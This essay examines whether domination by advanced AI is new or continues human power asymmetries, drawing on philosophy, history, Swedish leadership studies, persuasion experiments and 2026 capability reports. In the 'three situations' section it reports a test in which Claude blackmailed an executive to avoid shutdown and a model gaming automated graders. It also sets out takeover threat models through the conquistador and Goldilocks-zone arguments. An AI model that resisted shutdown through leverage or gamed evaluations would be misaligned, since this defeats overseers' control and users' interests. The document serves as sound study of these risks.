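# Is domination by advanced AI a new situation or an extension of human power asymmetries?

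## The question and its terms

Domination by advanced AI, a subject on the border between AI safety and political philosophy, concerns the position people would be in if they shared the world with AI systems far more capable than any human. Unequal relations like this are old. Patients rely on doctors whose reasoning they cannot check, employees work for companies that know far more about the business than they do, subjects obey rulers, and conquerors with better weapons or organisation have taken over whole peoples. People therefore have a good deal of experience with what gives the strong their advantage, what restrains them, and how the weak can tell whether the strong are serving or exploiting them. It is an open question how much of this experience would carry over to AI. If most of it does, people already know roughly what the remedies are (courts, elections, competition, treaties),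 but if little of it does, a society that relied on those remedies might find out too late that they do not work on AI.

### A country of geniuses

A thought experiment by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) makes the question easier to handle. He imagines that a country of 50 million people appears around 2027, each of them much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. The reader plays the national security adviser of a major state, who has to assess the newcomers and decide how to respond. Amodei, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), thinks a competent official would probably report the "single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever".

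The picture gets some important things right. It presents ability as collective, which makes it unnecessary to ask whether one AI system is cleverer than one physicist. It places the observer outside, where the weaker party always stands, trying to judge a stronger party by its actions. It also accounts for speed. Amodei points out that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans. Even at a hundred times human speed, the country would have almost two years of thinking time in the week an adviser spends on a briefing.

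Amodei concedes that the analogy is imperfect in one respect, since the inhabitants' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien. This is a large concession, because much of what states do to one another, from deterrence to trade deals, depends on knowing what people need, want and fear. An adviser facing 50 million human geniuses would already know that they need food and sleep, that most of them love their children and fear prison, and that some could be bribed.

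The image of a country also understates both the control that humans have over AI systems at the start and the dependence on AI that could weaken it. AI systems run in data centres that companies own, and their owners can copy them, retrain them or switch them off, which no government can do to a foreign population. But no border separates these systems from the people who use them. Amodei notes, in a passage that Axios quotes, that some AI companies have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, and the adviser's own staff would presumably use AI to help prepare the briefing.

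Fifty million people each have their own will, so it matters a great deal whether they act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit's distinction between a collection of people and a group agent, which has certain shared beliefs, attitudes and intentions. The students in an ordinary classroom could drive out their professor if they all chose to, but they have made no plan to act together, so the professor can safely ignore the possibility. The word "country" leaves open whether 50 million copies of one AI model would be more like the classroom or an army. Because they share their training, the copies might coordinate much more easily than strangers do, or they might only make the same mistakes at the same time.

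Last, Amodei's description is vague about how far the systems would exceed human ability. A Nobel laureate's work is hard, but other specialists can follow it given time. Humans could still check the work of people somewhat more capable than a laureate, slowly and with effort, but they might not be able to check the work of far more capable systems. The description covers both cases, and they could call for quite different advice.

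### Capability, power and domination

Several words in this debate carry two or three meanings at once, so it helps to fix them.

Capability is what an agent can get done across tasks. It includes intelligence, but also speed, numbers, knowledge and coordination. A surgeon is more capable than her patient at removing an appendix. A surgical team with an anaesthetist and a scanner is more capable than the surgeon alone, even though none of its members has become more intelligent.

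Power is the ability to get one's way in the world, including against resistance. A skilled surgeon has little power over a patient who refuses to sign the consent form. A tax office can take money out of a citizen's wages without his agreement, even if its clerks are no more intelligent than he is. Capability and power can therefore each exist without much of the other. How readily capability turns into power is a factual question, and much of the argument about AI depends on it.

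Domination means being subject to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not the other ever uses it. A landlord dominates a tenant with no lease if he can evict her tomorrow, even if he is a kind man who never would. This idea comes from the republican theory of freedom, a school of political philosophy named after ancient Rome and unrelated to the American party. The tax office, by contrast, has to follow published law and answer appeals, and the legislature above it has to face voters. To the extent that these controls work, the tax office has power over citizens without dominating them. Domination comes in degrees, and a tax office dominates citizens to some extent if their appeals have no effect.

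The word "another" makes the definition difficult to apply to AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republican theorists such as Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that only an agent can dominate, meaning something with a general ability to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. Bad weather can ruin a farmer, but it does not dominate him. If AI systems are not agents in this sense, then talk of domination by AI is a metaphor, and the real dominators are whoever owns the systems. Other theorists, including Alex Gourevitch and Dorothea Gädeke, argue that economic structures and social norms can dominate people without any particular master. On their account, it would matter much less whether an AI system has beliefs. To compare AI with human superiors, it seems enough that the system pursues goals over time, adjusts its actions to obstacles, and can interfere with what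 people do.

Two further terms describe the size of a capability gap. A bounded asymmetry is small enough that the weaker side can still judge and correct the stronger. A surgical patient cannot operate on herself, but she can get a second opinion, look up the hospital's survival rates, and notice afterwards whether she is well. In a radical asymmetry, the weaker side can no longer judge the stronger independently. A dog at the vet's is in roughly this position. It cannot tell a vaccination from an assault or get a second opinion, so its welfare depends on whether the humans mean well.

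Both terms describe what the weaker side can check, so no test score marks the border between them. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody has established that one exists. Such a system would make radical asymmetry likely but not certain, because checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding one. For example, anyone can see whether a key turns in a lock.

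### Three situations that people confuse

"AI takes over" can describe at least three situations, and they differ in who holds the power.

In one of them, humans use AI to dominate other humans. Amodei treats this as a separate danger from AI systems with goals of their own, and his main example is a state that uses AI to build a totalitarian order. He also names AI companies, his own industry, which could use their products to manipulate the people who rely on them. A small-scale version may already exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouse and delivery workers under software that assigns their workloads, cuts their paid hours and can dismiss them, typically with no way for them to contest the result. Although the software is new, an employer chose to install it and could remove it.

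In another, AI systems act on goals of their own that differ from those their makers or users intended. Such systems are usually called misaligned. Axios recounts an example that Anthropic disclosed from its own testing, in which the company's model Claude blackmailed an executive over a supposed affair to avoid being shut down. The test is little evidence of whether a system could succeed at anything of the kind outside one, but it makes it hard to maintain that such behaviour is only fictional. In his review *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes a less dramatic and more common form. He finds GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026, very good at producing what an automated grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

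In the remaining situation, nobody intends harm. A benevolent AI runs the hospitals, the power grid and the courts better than people did, everyone comes to depend on it, and nobody could take the work back if they wanted to. Whether people have lost anything important despite the good results is a question about the value of freedom, which can't be settled by safety tests.

One way to tell the situations apart is to ask who would win if the humans in charge and the AI system disagreed. The humans would win if they were ruling through AI, but not if the system were misaligned and strong enough to defy them. Under a benevolent AI, the disagreement may never come up, so nobody would find out who would have won. One situation can also turn into another. A dictator who replaces his police and army with AI systems rules only as long as those systems obey him, and his subjects might not notice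 if the systems stopped obeying.

### How capable systems are in late 2026

At the end of November 2026, the newest AI systems outperform the best humans on some hard tests but still make errors that a sensible colleague would not. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's latest model solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form that a computer can check step by step. The model also scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from so many fields that no single scholar could answer most of them, though TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) makes clear that this figure is Anthropic's own. Independent comparisons show that ability is uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa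 and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but finds it bad at software engineering. On a test of factual recall that runs from -100 to +100, the best score reported in Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) was 54. When Anthropic gave research problems to outside participants, 13 of the 16 who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the new model, but no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic's document on the exercise, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment".

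AI research is the field to watch because systems that could build their own successors might widen the gap quickly. Current systems cannot yet do this. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that, by Anthropic's count, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. The ratings deserve some caution because Claude made them.

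In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, followed with an outside estimate after spending eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because of AI, with human researchers still in control. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised another of METR's conclusions, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative,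 so outsiders can check only part of this.

So Amodei's country has not arrived, and for the people who build these systems the asymmetry still looks bounded. They can follow most of what the systems do and overrule it, but they look at very little of it. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only around 50 of those go to a human reviewer. The volume already limits human judgement, even when people could follow the systems' reasoning.

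### Continuity, novelty and the view in between

On the continuity view, advanced AI extends power asymmetries that people already live under. No citizen was ever a match for a state, and no worker understands the whole of the company that employs him, so comparing one human mind with one AI system is the wrong comparison. People have kept some freedom under such superiors through law, rivalry among the strong, and their own ability to refuse or leave, but seldom by being equally clever. AI reaches them through companies and governments, which are subject to the same controls. Impersonal domination also has precedents. According to William Clare Roberts's reading, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Marx thought that market forces dominate everyone who must produce what is profitable or fail.

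The novelty view starts from the fact that all earlier dominant powers consisted of human beings. Armies need soldiers who will fire, companies need staff who turn up for work, and even the cleverest minister thinks in a way that another minister can eventually follow. If the restraints on the strong depended on facts like these, an AI to which they did not apply would escape the restraints. Their past reliability would be no reassurance, because the historical record contains only contests between humans.

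People who hold the mixed view think some parts of the situation are new and others are not. A company that grows rich by selling a useful AI product is gaining power in a historically familiar way. A system that needed no human labour, or whose reasoning no human could follow, would be new. People who hold this view therefore need to examine each restraint on power separately, to see what made it work and whether that condition still holds with AI. The answer may also change over time, if the old controls suffice while the asymmetry is bounded but fail once it becomes radical. But the parts may not matter equally. If one unfamiliar feature were enough for humans to lose control, the familiar features would offer little reassurance, and the mixed view would recommend much the same precautions as the novelty view.

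## What greater ability has won for individuals and for conquerors

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that no human being is strong or clever enough to be safe from others. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he granted that some people are visibly stronger or quicker than others, but argued that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either in secret or by joining with others who share the danger. He thought minds were more equal still, because practical wisdom comes from experience, which everyone gains with time. His evidence was that almost everyone is content with their own share of wisdom.

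People who are equally vulnerable in this sense can still differ greatly in talent. Hobbes built a theory of the state on this vulnerability, since people who cannot rely on their own strength have reason to accept a common ruler. But a secret attack on the strongest works only because he has to eat, sleep and sometimes turn his back, and a conspiracy works only if the weak can talk to one another without his finding out. An AI system that ran in many data centres at once would not have those unguarded moments, and if it also handled people's messages, they would find it hard to conspire against it. Whether a large lead in ability makes anyone safe from the weak is partly an empirical question, and humans differ enough in ability to provide some evidence.

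### Clever people in high office

People often remark that the clever do not rule, pointing to professors who obey laws written by politicians who got worse marks, and engineers who work for managers who could not do their jobs. If intelligence brought so little power, a very intelligent AI would be less alarming. Sweden allows an unusually good test of the claim because for decades its army examined nearly every 18-year-old man, long before anyone knew which of them would hold power.

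*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) linked these examinations to company records for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. Each conscript took a test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and a psychologist interviewed him to score his noncognitive ability, which includes emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) outscored 83% of men on the cognitive test and 92% in the interview, and was taller than 74%. On a weighted combination of all three measures, he was ahead of 95%.

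Most heads of large companies are clever, but not exceptionally so. Fewer than a fifth were in the top 5% for cognitive ability, and doctors, lawyers and engineers had slightly higher average scores. Adams and colleagues estimated that an extra centimetre of height helped a man become a chief executive about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. For every man who ran a large company, more than 100 other corporate managers had a better combination of cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height than the median large-company chief, but never got such a job. Large-company chiefs earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and Adams and colleagues could attribute only about a tenth of that premium to these traits.

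Male politicians in Sweden have scored well above average on the army's cognitive test, even though able people can usually find better-paid work. For *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) collected the records of more than 200,000 people who ran for municipal councils or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010, and matched the men among them with their army scores. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament about 0.84, which on a bell curve puts them ahead of roughly 75% and 80% of men. Average scores rose at every step from defeated candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Family privilege explains little of this, since the politicians' lead over their own brothers was 70% as large as their lead over the population. Doctors scored higher than any group of politicians.

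The popular remark is therefore wrong as stated. Ability helps people rise in both business and politics, though it leaves most of the difference between those who rise and those who don't unexplained. The results come from one peaceful country where people gain office by winning votes or impressing a board, and other talents might help people rise in a civil war. The army's scale also stopped at nine, the score received by the top 4% of men, so neither study can distinguish a bright student from someone with once-in-a-generation ability. This is the most serious gap for a comparison with AI, which concerns ability far beyond the top of the scale.

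### How wide the human range is

A common reply to evidence of this kind is that the distance between an average person and a genius is tiny compared with the distance between a genius and a superintelligence, so the Swedish figures show only the effects of tiny differences. The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that the human range is so narrow. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of gaps she sees in the argument that AI threatens human existence, gives the example of chess. Programs reached human amateur level in the 1950s but did not play at world champion level until 1997, so they took about forty years to cross this supposedly small range. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart. The gap between amateurs and a player who moves at random might be anything from 400 to 2,800 points, according to guesses from an internet forum that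 Grace treats as rough.

Chess ratings are useful here because they translate into results. A player whose rating is *d* points below the opponent's has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players expect 50%, and a player 400 points behind expects about 9%. Magnus Carlsen, for years the highest-rated human, has had a rating of about 2,840. An ordinary club player might be 1,250 points below him and would expect about 0.08%, or one point in some 1,300 games. The best chess engines have ratings of around 3,600 on lists of their own. If Carlsen is about 750 points behind them, he expects about 1.3%, which would be one draw in 38 games and no wins.

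The second figure is less reliable than the first. A rating only measures results against players in the same pool. Engines and people are rated in separate pools and rarely play each other in serious games, so their ratings can't be compared directly. Carlsen's expected score would be about 4% if the true gap were 550 points and about 0.4% if it were 950. The formula is also an extrapolation at gaps this large, because hardly anyone plays thousands of games against an opponent so much stronger.

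Taken at face value, though, the ratings put the club player further below Carlsen than Carlsen is below the engine. Most people already have no chance against the best human at chess, which gives some support to the continuity view. But the club player can rely on other experts to check the champion. If the champion claimed that a sacrifice won by force, a dozen grandmasters could analyse the position, several of them eager to prove him wrong, and the club player could read their verdict. Because human ability is spread across many levels, and people can check those a little above them, the champion's advantage over everyone else together stays limited even when the gap between two individuals is enormous. No human is close enough to a top engine's level to check it this way, so a grandmaster who wants to check its judgement of a difficult position uses another engine.

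Greater ability may also achieve less elsewhere than it does in chess. Grace notes that some tasks have little "headroom", meaning room to improve on human performance. No intelligence can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because the atmosphere is chaotic. A struggle for power might also have little headroom if its outcome depends mostly on accidents. Grace guesses that most important tasks have a lot of headroom, and she thinks contests are especially likely to, because being better than one's opponent helps however good both already are.

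### Small armies and their allies

The largest gaps in human ability have been between groups, because groups accumulate tools and knowledge over generations. In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. Two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec Empire and one of the largest cities in the world. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro took 168 men to Cajamarca in Peru and captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands camped nearby.

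Arguments about AI often cite these conquests as a precedent. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk based on his earlier essays, Daniel Kokotajlo uses them to dispute what he considers a simplistic model of military takeover, in which nobody could seize the world without first being stronger than the rest of it combined. The conquistadors began with a minute share of the power in the regions they took, and their equipment was better than their enemies' but not overwhelmingly so. Kokotajlo attributes their success to a moderate lead in technology and a lead in strategy and diplomacy gained from earlier expeditions. If that was enough for them, an AI might also need only a moderate lead.

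One objection is that disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had just driven the Spaniards out. In Peru an epidemic, probably also smallpox, had killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had then fought a civil war that was barely over when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answers with a case from a region where disease gave Europeans no such advantage. Within a few years, Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the main ports of the Indian Ocean, for Portugal with forces that usually included only about a thousand Europeans. However, Albuquerque's ships and cannon gave him an advantage that Cortés did not have on land, and he captured a few ports rather than an empire and failed to take Aden.

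Historians raise the more damaging objection that the armies were not small. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall argues that the familiar story leaves out most of the people who fought on the winning side. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés commanded fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous soldiers, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Pizarro had similar help from the Huanca and other peoples whom the Incas had subdued. The conquerors' own accounts are a poor guide to who did what. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish letters and memoirs presented the conquest as a just war and the native population as childlike. Writers with that aim had little reason to credit their Indigenous allies.

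Kokotajlo has since read several histories of the conquests and has not changed his overall opinion. He can accept the point about allies, because he already counts winning allies among the conquistadors' skills. But five hundred well-armed strangers could not have defeated the Aztec Empire alone, so the cases lend little support to the idea that a small AI system could defeat humanity alone. They support a different scenario, in which human factions use AI against each other and the AI ends up in charge. The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons to ally with the Spaniards. They had fought them first and found them formidable, they had a dangerous enemy next door, and there were very few Spaniards. They could not have known how many more would come. Tlaxcala kept special privileges for its help, but as a subject of the Spanish crown.

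Such ventures did not always succeed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Even when the conquerors won, their lead could narrow. Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had installed as a puppet, rebelled in 1536, and his soldiers learned to fight cavalry on steep ground and to use captured weapons. He failed to retake Cusco, but an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. These wars were lopsided, but they were fought between people who could watch and copy each other and guess what the other side wanted. There is no reason to think that Cortés was more intelligent than the rulers he defeated.

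### Creatures who cannot make their resentment felt

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume considers a wider gap. He imagines rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment", whatever people did to them. Hume thinks humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not apply and the creatures would have no rights or property except what their masters chose to leave them. In his view, people keep rules of justice because everyone gains from them, and the masters in his example would gain nothing by following them.

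Hume's creatures lack the equality that Hobbes saw among people. They cannot kill the strongest, in secret or together, so the strongest have no need to bargain with them. Hume believed that animals are in this position. He also wrote that the superiority of Europeans in the Americas *tempted* them to imagine that they stood as far above the Indians as people do above animals, and to throw off justice and even humanity. The real gap, in Hume's account, was much smaller than Europeans imagined, but it was enough to make them act as if they were right.

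In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines substantially more intelligent than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem. Some ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now survive only as far as humans allow. A weaker party can suffer severe losses without anyone being hostile to it, as gorillas did when people cleared their forests, mostly for farmland or timber.

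Gorillas, however, did not design humans, choose their training or own the buildings they lived in. Humans start with all of these advantages over AI, though they may not keep them. It is also doubtful that intelligence made humans dominant. Grace thinks people are powerful largely because they share and accumulate discoveries, and that without their culture they are much like other animals. An unarmed person who met a gorilla in the forest would not dominate it. Intelligence alone does not obviously rank species either, and she observes that elephants do not rule gnats. The ability to learn from others and act together in large numbers may have mattered most for humans. AI systems that copy what they know from one machine to another could be very good at both.

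### Talking people round

Somebody had to talk both Hobbes's conspirators and Cortés's allies into joining. An AI system with no army would depend on persuasion even more. Persuasion is one of the few routes from capability to power that researchers can measure directly, and in June 2026 Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported that AI was already ahead. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covers four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, chatted with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which partner they had.

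The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had voted on which issues to use, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations did slightly worse than the debaters. Later, 43 debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

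In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The AI's lead came from writing more, and faster. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of checkable claims seems to be what persuades people, and the unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed one. On this evidence, the AI had no deeper insight into people than a good debater has. Its advantage was closer to that of greater numbers, as if each participant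 had faced a whole team of debaters typing at once. That is still greater capability, and outside an experiment nobody would make the AI slow down.

Participants were also bad at detecting false claims. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Here the weaker side was already unable to judge the stronger within a single conversation, though anyone could have checked the claims afterwards.

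Changing someone's opinion in a paid online chat, however, is much less than winning an ally. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to detect, and the effect on donations had disappeared for both. All the persuaders were strangers to the participants, and the researchers caution that AI might have no such advantage over a friend or a family doctor. The results are better evidence about advertising and election campaigns, where small, brief effects on millions of people can matter, than about an AI recruiting followers for a takeover. In a campaign, the power would go first to whoever paid for the AI or controlled what it argued for.

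### How strong an AI would have to be

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) argues in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that if AI systems gained great power, by persuasion or otherwise, humans would not automatically lose theirs. He distinguishes power to do things from power over people. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains a great deal of power to do things, and so do the patients who recover. The standard argument that AI systems would seek power is that money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. That argument concerns power to do things, which one party can gain without another losing any.

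The argument therefore needs a further step. One possibility is that AI systems would want to control people to use their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off. Bales points out that this requires a "Goldilocks zone", in which the systems are strong enough to overpower humans but weak enough to need human workers or fear human resistance. The conquistadors were in that zone, since they could defeat local armies but needed local people to mine silver and grow food. A far more capable AI might have no use for human labour and nothing to fear from people. Even inside the zone, force would have to benefit the systems more than trade. Winners also suffer losses in war, and humans could fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

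The other possibility, which resembles the gorillas' situation, is that AI systems could take land, energy and materials that people need without aiming to rule them. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but it would be catastrophic only if the systems had what Bales calls broadly scoped goals, which extend so far in time and scale that more resources are always useful. A system whose goal is to give good advice on a share purchase within the next minute has no reason to take the planet's resources.

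Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment, in which people could no longer build decent lives or influence the course of civilisation, require extremely powerful AI with goals of this sort. He finds the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative, but accepts that the case for disempowerment would be fairly strong if they existed. AI could dominate people more easily. Bales thinks that if AI systems were numerous, highly capable and in charge of the main military and economic systems, they would plausibly dominate people in the republican sense even if they never used their power. This could happen whether or not the systems needed human labour or had unlimited goals.

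Grace questions the earlier step, from intelligence to power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, but very little of that intelligence was his own. Someone twice as clever as Bob would have a somewhat larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology twice as good. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. By the same reasoning, an AI somewhat cleverer than any human should not be able to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

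Power also comes from money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty, and Grace sees no reason to assume that the cleverer party will overcome a disadvantage in all of these. AI systems may be unable to own property or vote, their owners may keep what the systems earn, and employers may avoid them because nobody can verify their goals. She adds that companies already pursue goals with abilities far beyond any individual's, and people have not lost control of the world to them. She still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

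Her argument is strongest when applied to a single AI genius. She accepts that AI systems are probably better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, and that a group of them more capable than a large number of people could achieve a lot. Amodei's 50 million geniuses would be such a group, closer to a rival society than to a second von Neumann. They would still begin without property, votes or official positions, and would depend on people for them. Some people are already handing AI the work that goes with such positions, as Anthropic has done with part of its research.

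## Corporations and states as agents more capable than any person

Corporations and states are already more capable than any individual, as a large group of AI systems would be. An oil company can drill through kilometres of rock under the sea, and a tax authority can track the incomes of tens of millions of people, which none of their employees could do alone. Both carry on when their staff leave, and both sometimes act in ways that hardly anyone inside them would have chosen. Defenders of the continuity view think such institutions are a better precedent for advanced AI than a lone genius or a Spanish conqueror. People have lived with these institutions for centuries and have some idea of how to control them.

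### Artificial agents built out of people

David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023) makes this argument at book length. Runciman, a political theorist at Cambridge, begins by describing AI as machines that are vastly more powerful than people and work in ways people do not really understand. Everyone comes to rely on them, and they make life longer and richer, but they could also turn out to be deadly. He thinks this description also fits states and corporations, such as the United Kingdom, India, BP and Amazon, and that people have already lived through the same story with them.

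Runciman takes the idea from the opening of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which presents the state as an "artificial man", a mechanism that people build to protect themselves and that is much stronger than they are. Runciman stresses that Hobbes never called this mechanism intelligent. The state is "no smarter than the rest of us". Hobbes even thought that people tend to be stupider in groups than alone, and he wanted a state that would keep working with a fool on the throne. The state's strength is "superagency", Runciman's word for an ability to act on a scale that no person can match. It is therefore very capable without being very intelligent, whereas many people fear an AI that is brilliant but starts with hardly any means of acting. Runciman also raises the possibility that the power of the state and the power of computers could combine in ways that people cannot control.

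Modern institutions also spread easily. Runciman thinks modern states and companies follow a blueprint that works for very different people in very different places, which is how Denmark and South Korea could both become prosperous with little else in common. Ancient Rome was enormously powerful, but nobody could reproduce it elsewhere from a plan. Runciman credits modern institutions with much of the economic growth of the past two centuries, during which life expectancy more than doubled, and calls the change the First Singularity. Futurists use "the Singularity" for a moment when machines transform human life beyond recognition, and Runciman argues that a transformation on that scale has already happened once.

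Institutions also have no natural lifespan. Cambridge Literary Festival's event page for Runciman's talk *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs* (2023) describes them as entities that, "unlike us, need never die". In his book, Runciman writes more carefully that all of them die eventually, but one of his examples, the Catholic Church, has lasted for two thousand years. This matters to the weaker side because people can hope to outlive a tyrant, but a ruling party can replace its leaders for as long as it finds recruits.

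Runciman writes that states and corporations have so far never entirely escaped their human make-up, and that thinking machines may change that. In *Cyborgs Old & New*, a review of the book, Smith draws out the same warning, that AI could begin to direct itself and undermine the institutions that now use it. Runciman therefore does not expect AI simply to repeat this history, which puts him closer to the mixed view than his slogan that the handover has already happened suggests.

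### Systems that nobody fully understands

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also think AI resembles older systems, but they do not regard any of these systems, including AI, as an agent. Their *Economist* article, *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023), starts from an internet meme that shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from a horror novel, behind a friendly mask. Shoggoths were artificial servants that rebelled against their makers, so the meme suggests that AI might do the same. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the article, Farrell (2023) replies that markets, bureaucracies and even democracies are shoggoths too. People depend on them, yet find themselves "at the mercy of vast systems" when they lose a job to economic change or get caught in some official procedure.

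These systems can handle more information than any brain can hold because they discard most of it. A car manufacturer needs to know what a battery costs, but not how miners extract the lithium. *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls a summary like this price a coarse-graining, meaning a simplified picture of something complex that tries to keep its important features. The essay also counts census categories and opinion polls as coarse-grainings, and language models as coarse-grainings of the enormous bodies of text they are trained on.

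Simplified descriptions can shift power from some people to others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers would not have to inspect it themselves. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into bad to qualify the mixture for a more valuable grade, and they kept the profit. The farmers who had sold them the grain felt cheated but struggled to explain how a technical-seeming system was working against them. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to leave some citizens in the same position, aware that something is happening to them but unable to describe it.

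People have long had an incomplete understanding of systems more capable than themselves, but institutions and AI are hard to understand in somewhat different ways. An institution is usually too big to understand as a whole, whereas a language model is hard to understand even in one small part. Nobody can grasp a whole economy, yet anyone can ask a shopkeeper why she raised her prices and understand the answer. Farrell concedes that one can in principle follow the paper trail of an ordinary bureaucratic decision and make a plausible guess at the reasons for it, whereas how a language model weighs its input is at present "effectively incomprehensible". This makes a language model less like an institution in the respect that matters most to someone who wants to appeal against a decision.

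Writers who see domination by AI as an extension of human power asymmetries disagree about whether states, corporations or AI systems are agents. Runciman thinks states are. Farrell and Shalizi think that markets and bureaucracies have tendencies but no intentions, and that the same is true of AI. Their paper with two co-authors, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), compares large models to library catalogues. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants. They allow that future AI systems might be more like intelligent agents, but treat this as a separate debate.

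By late 2026 the debates are hard to keep separate. Unlike a library catalogue, AI systems can take a research task described in a few sentences, plan the work, run the experiments and try something else when an experiment fails. Farrell and Shalizi may still be right that nothing in the system wants anything, but it can still interfere with people's lives. Their strongest criticism is that developers train statistical models to do well on average, even though this makes them worse in rare or new situations, and the models may give no sign that they are in such a situation. They expect even much better models of this type to have this weakness.

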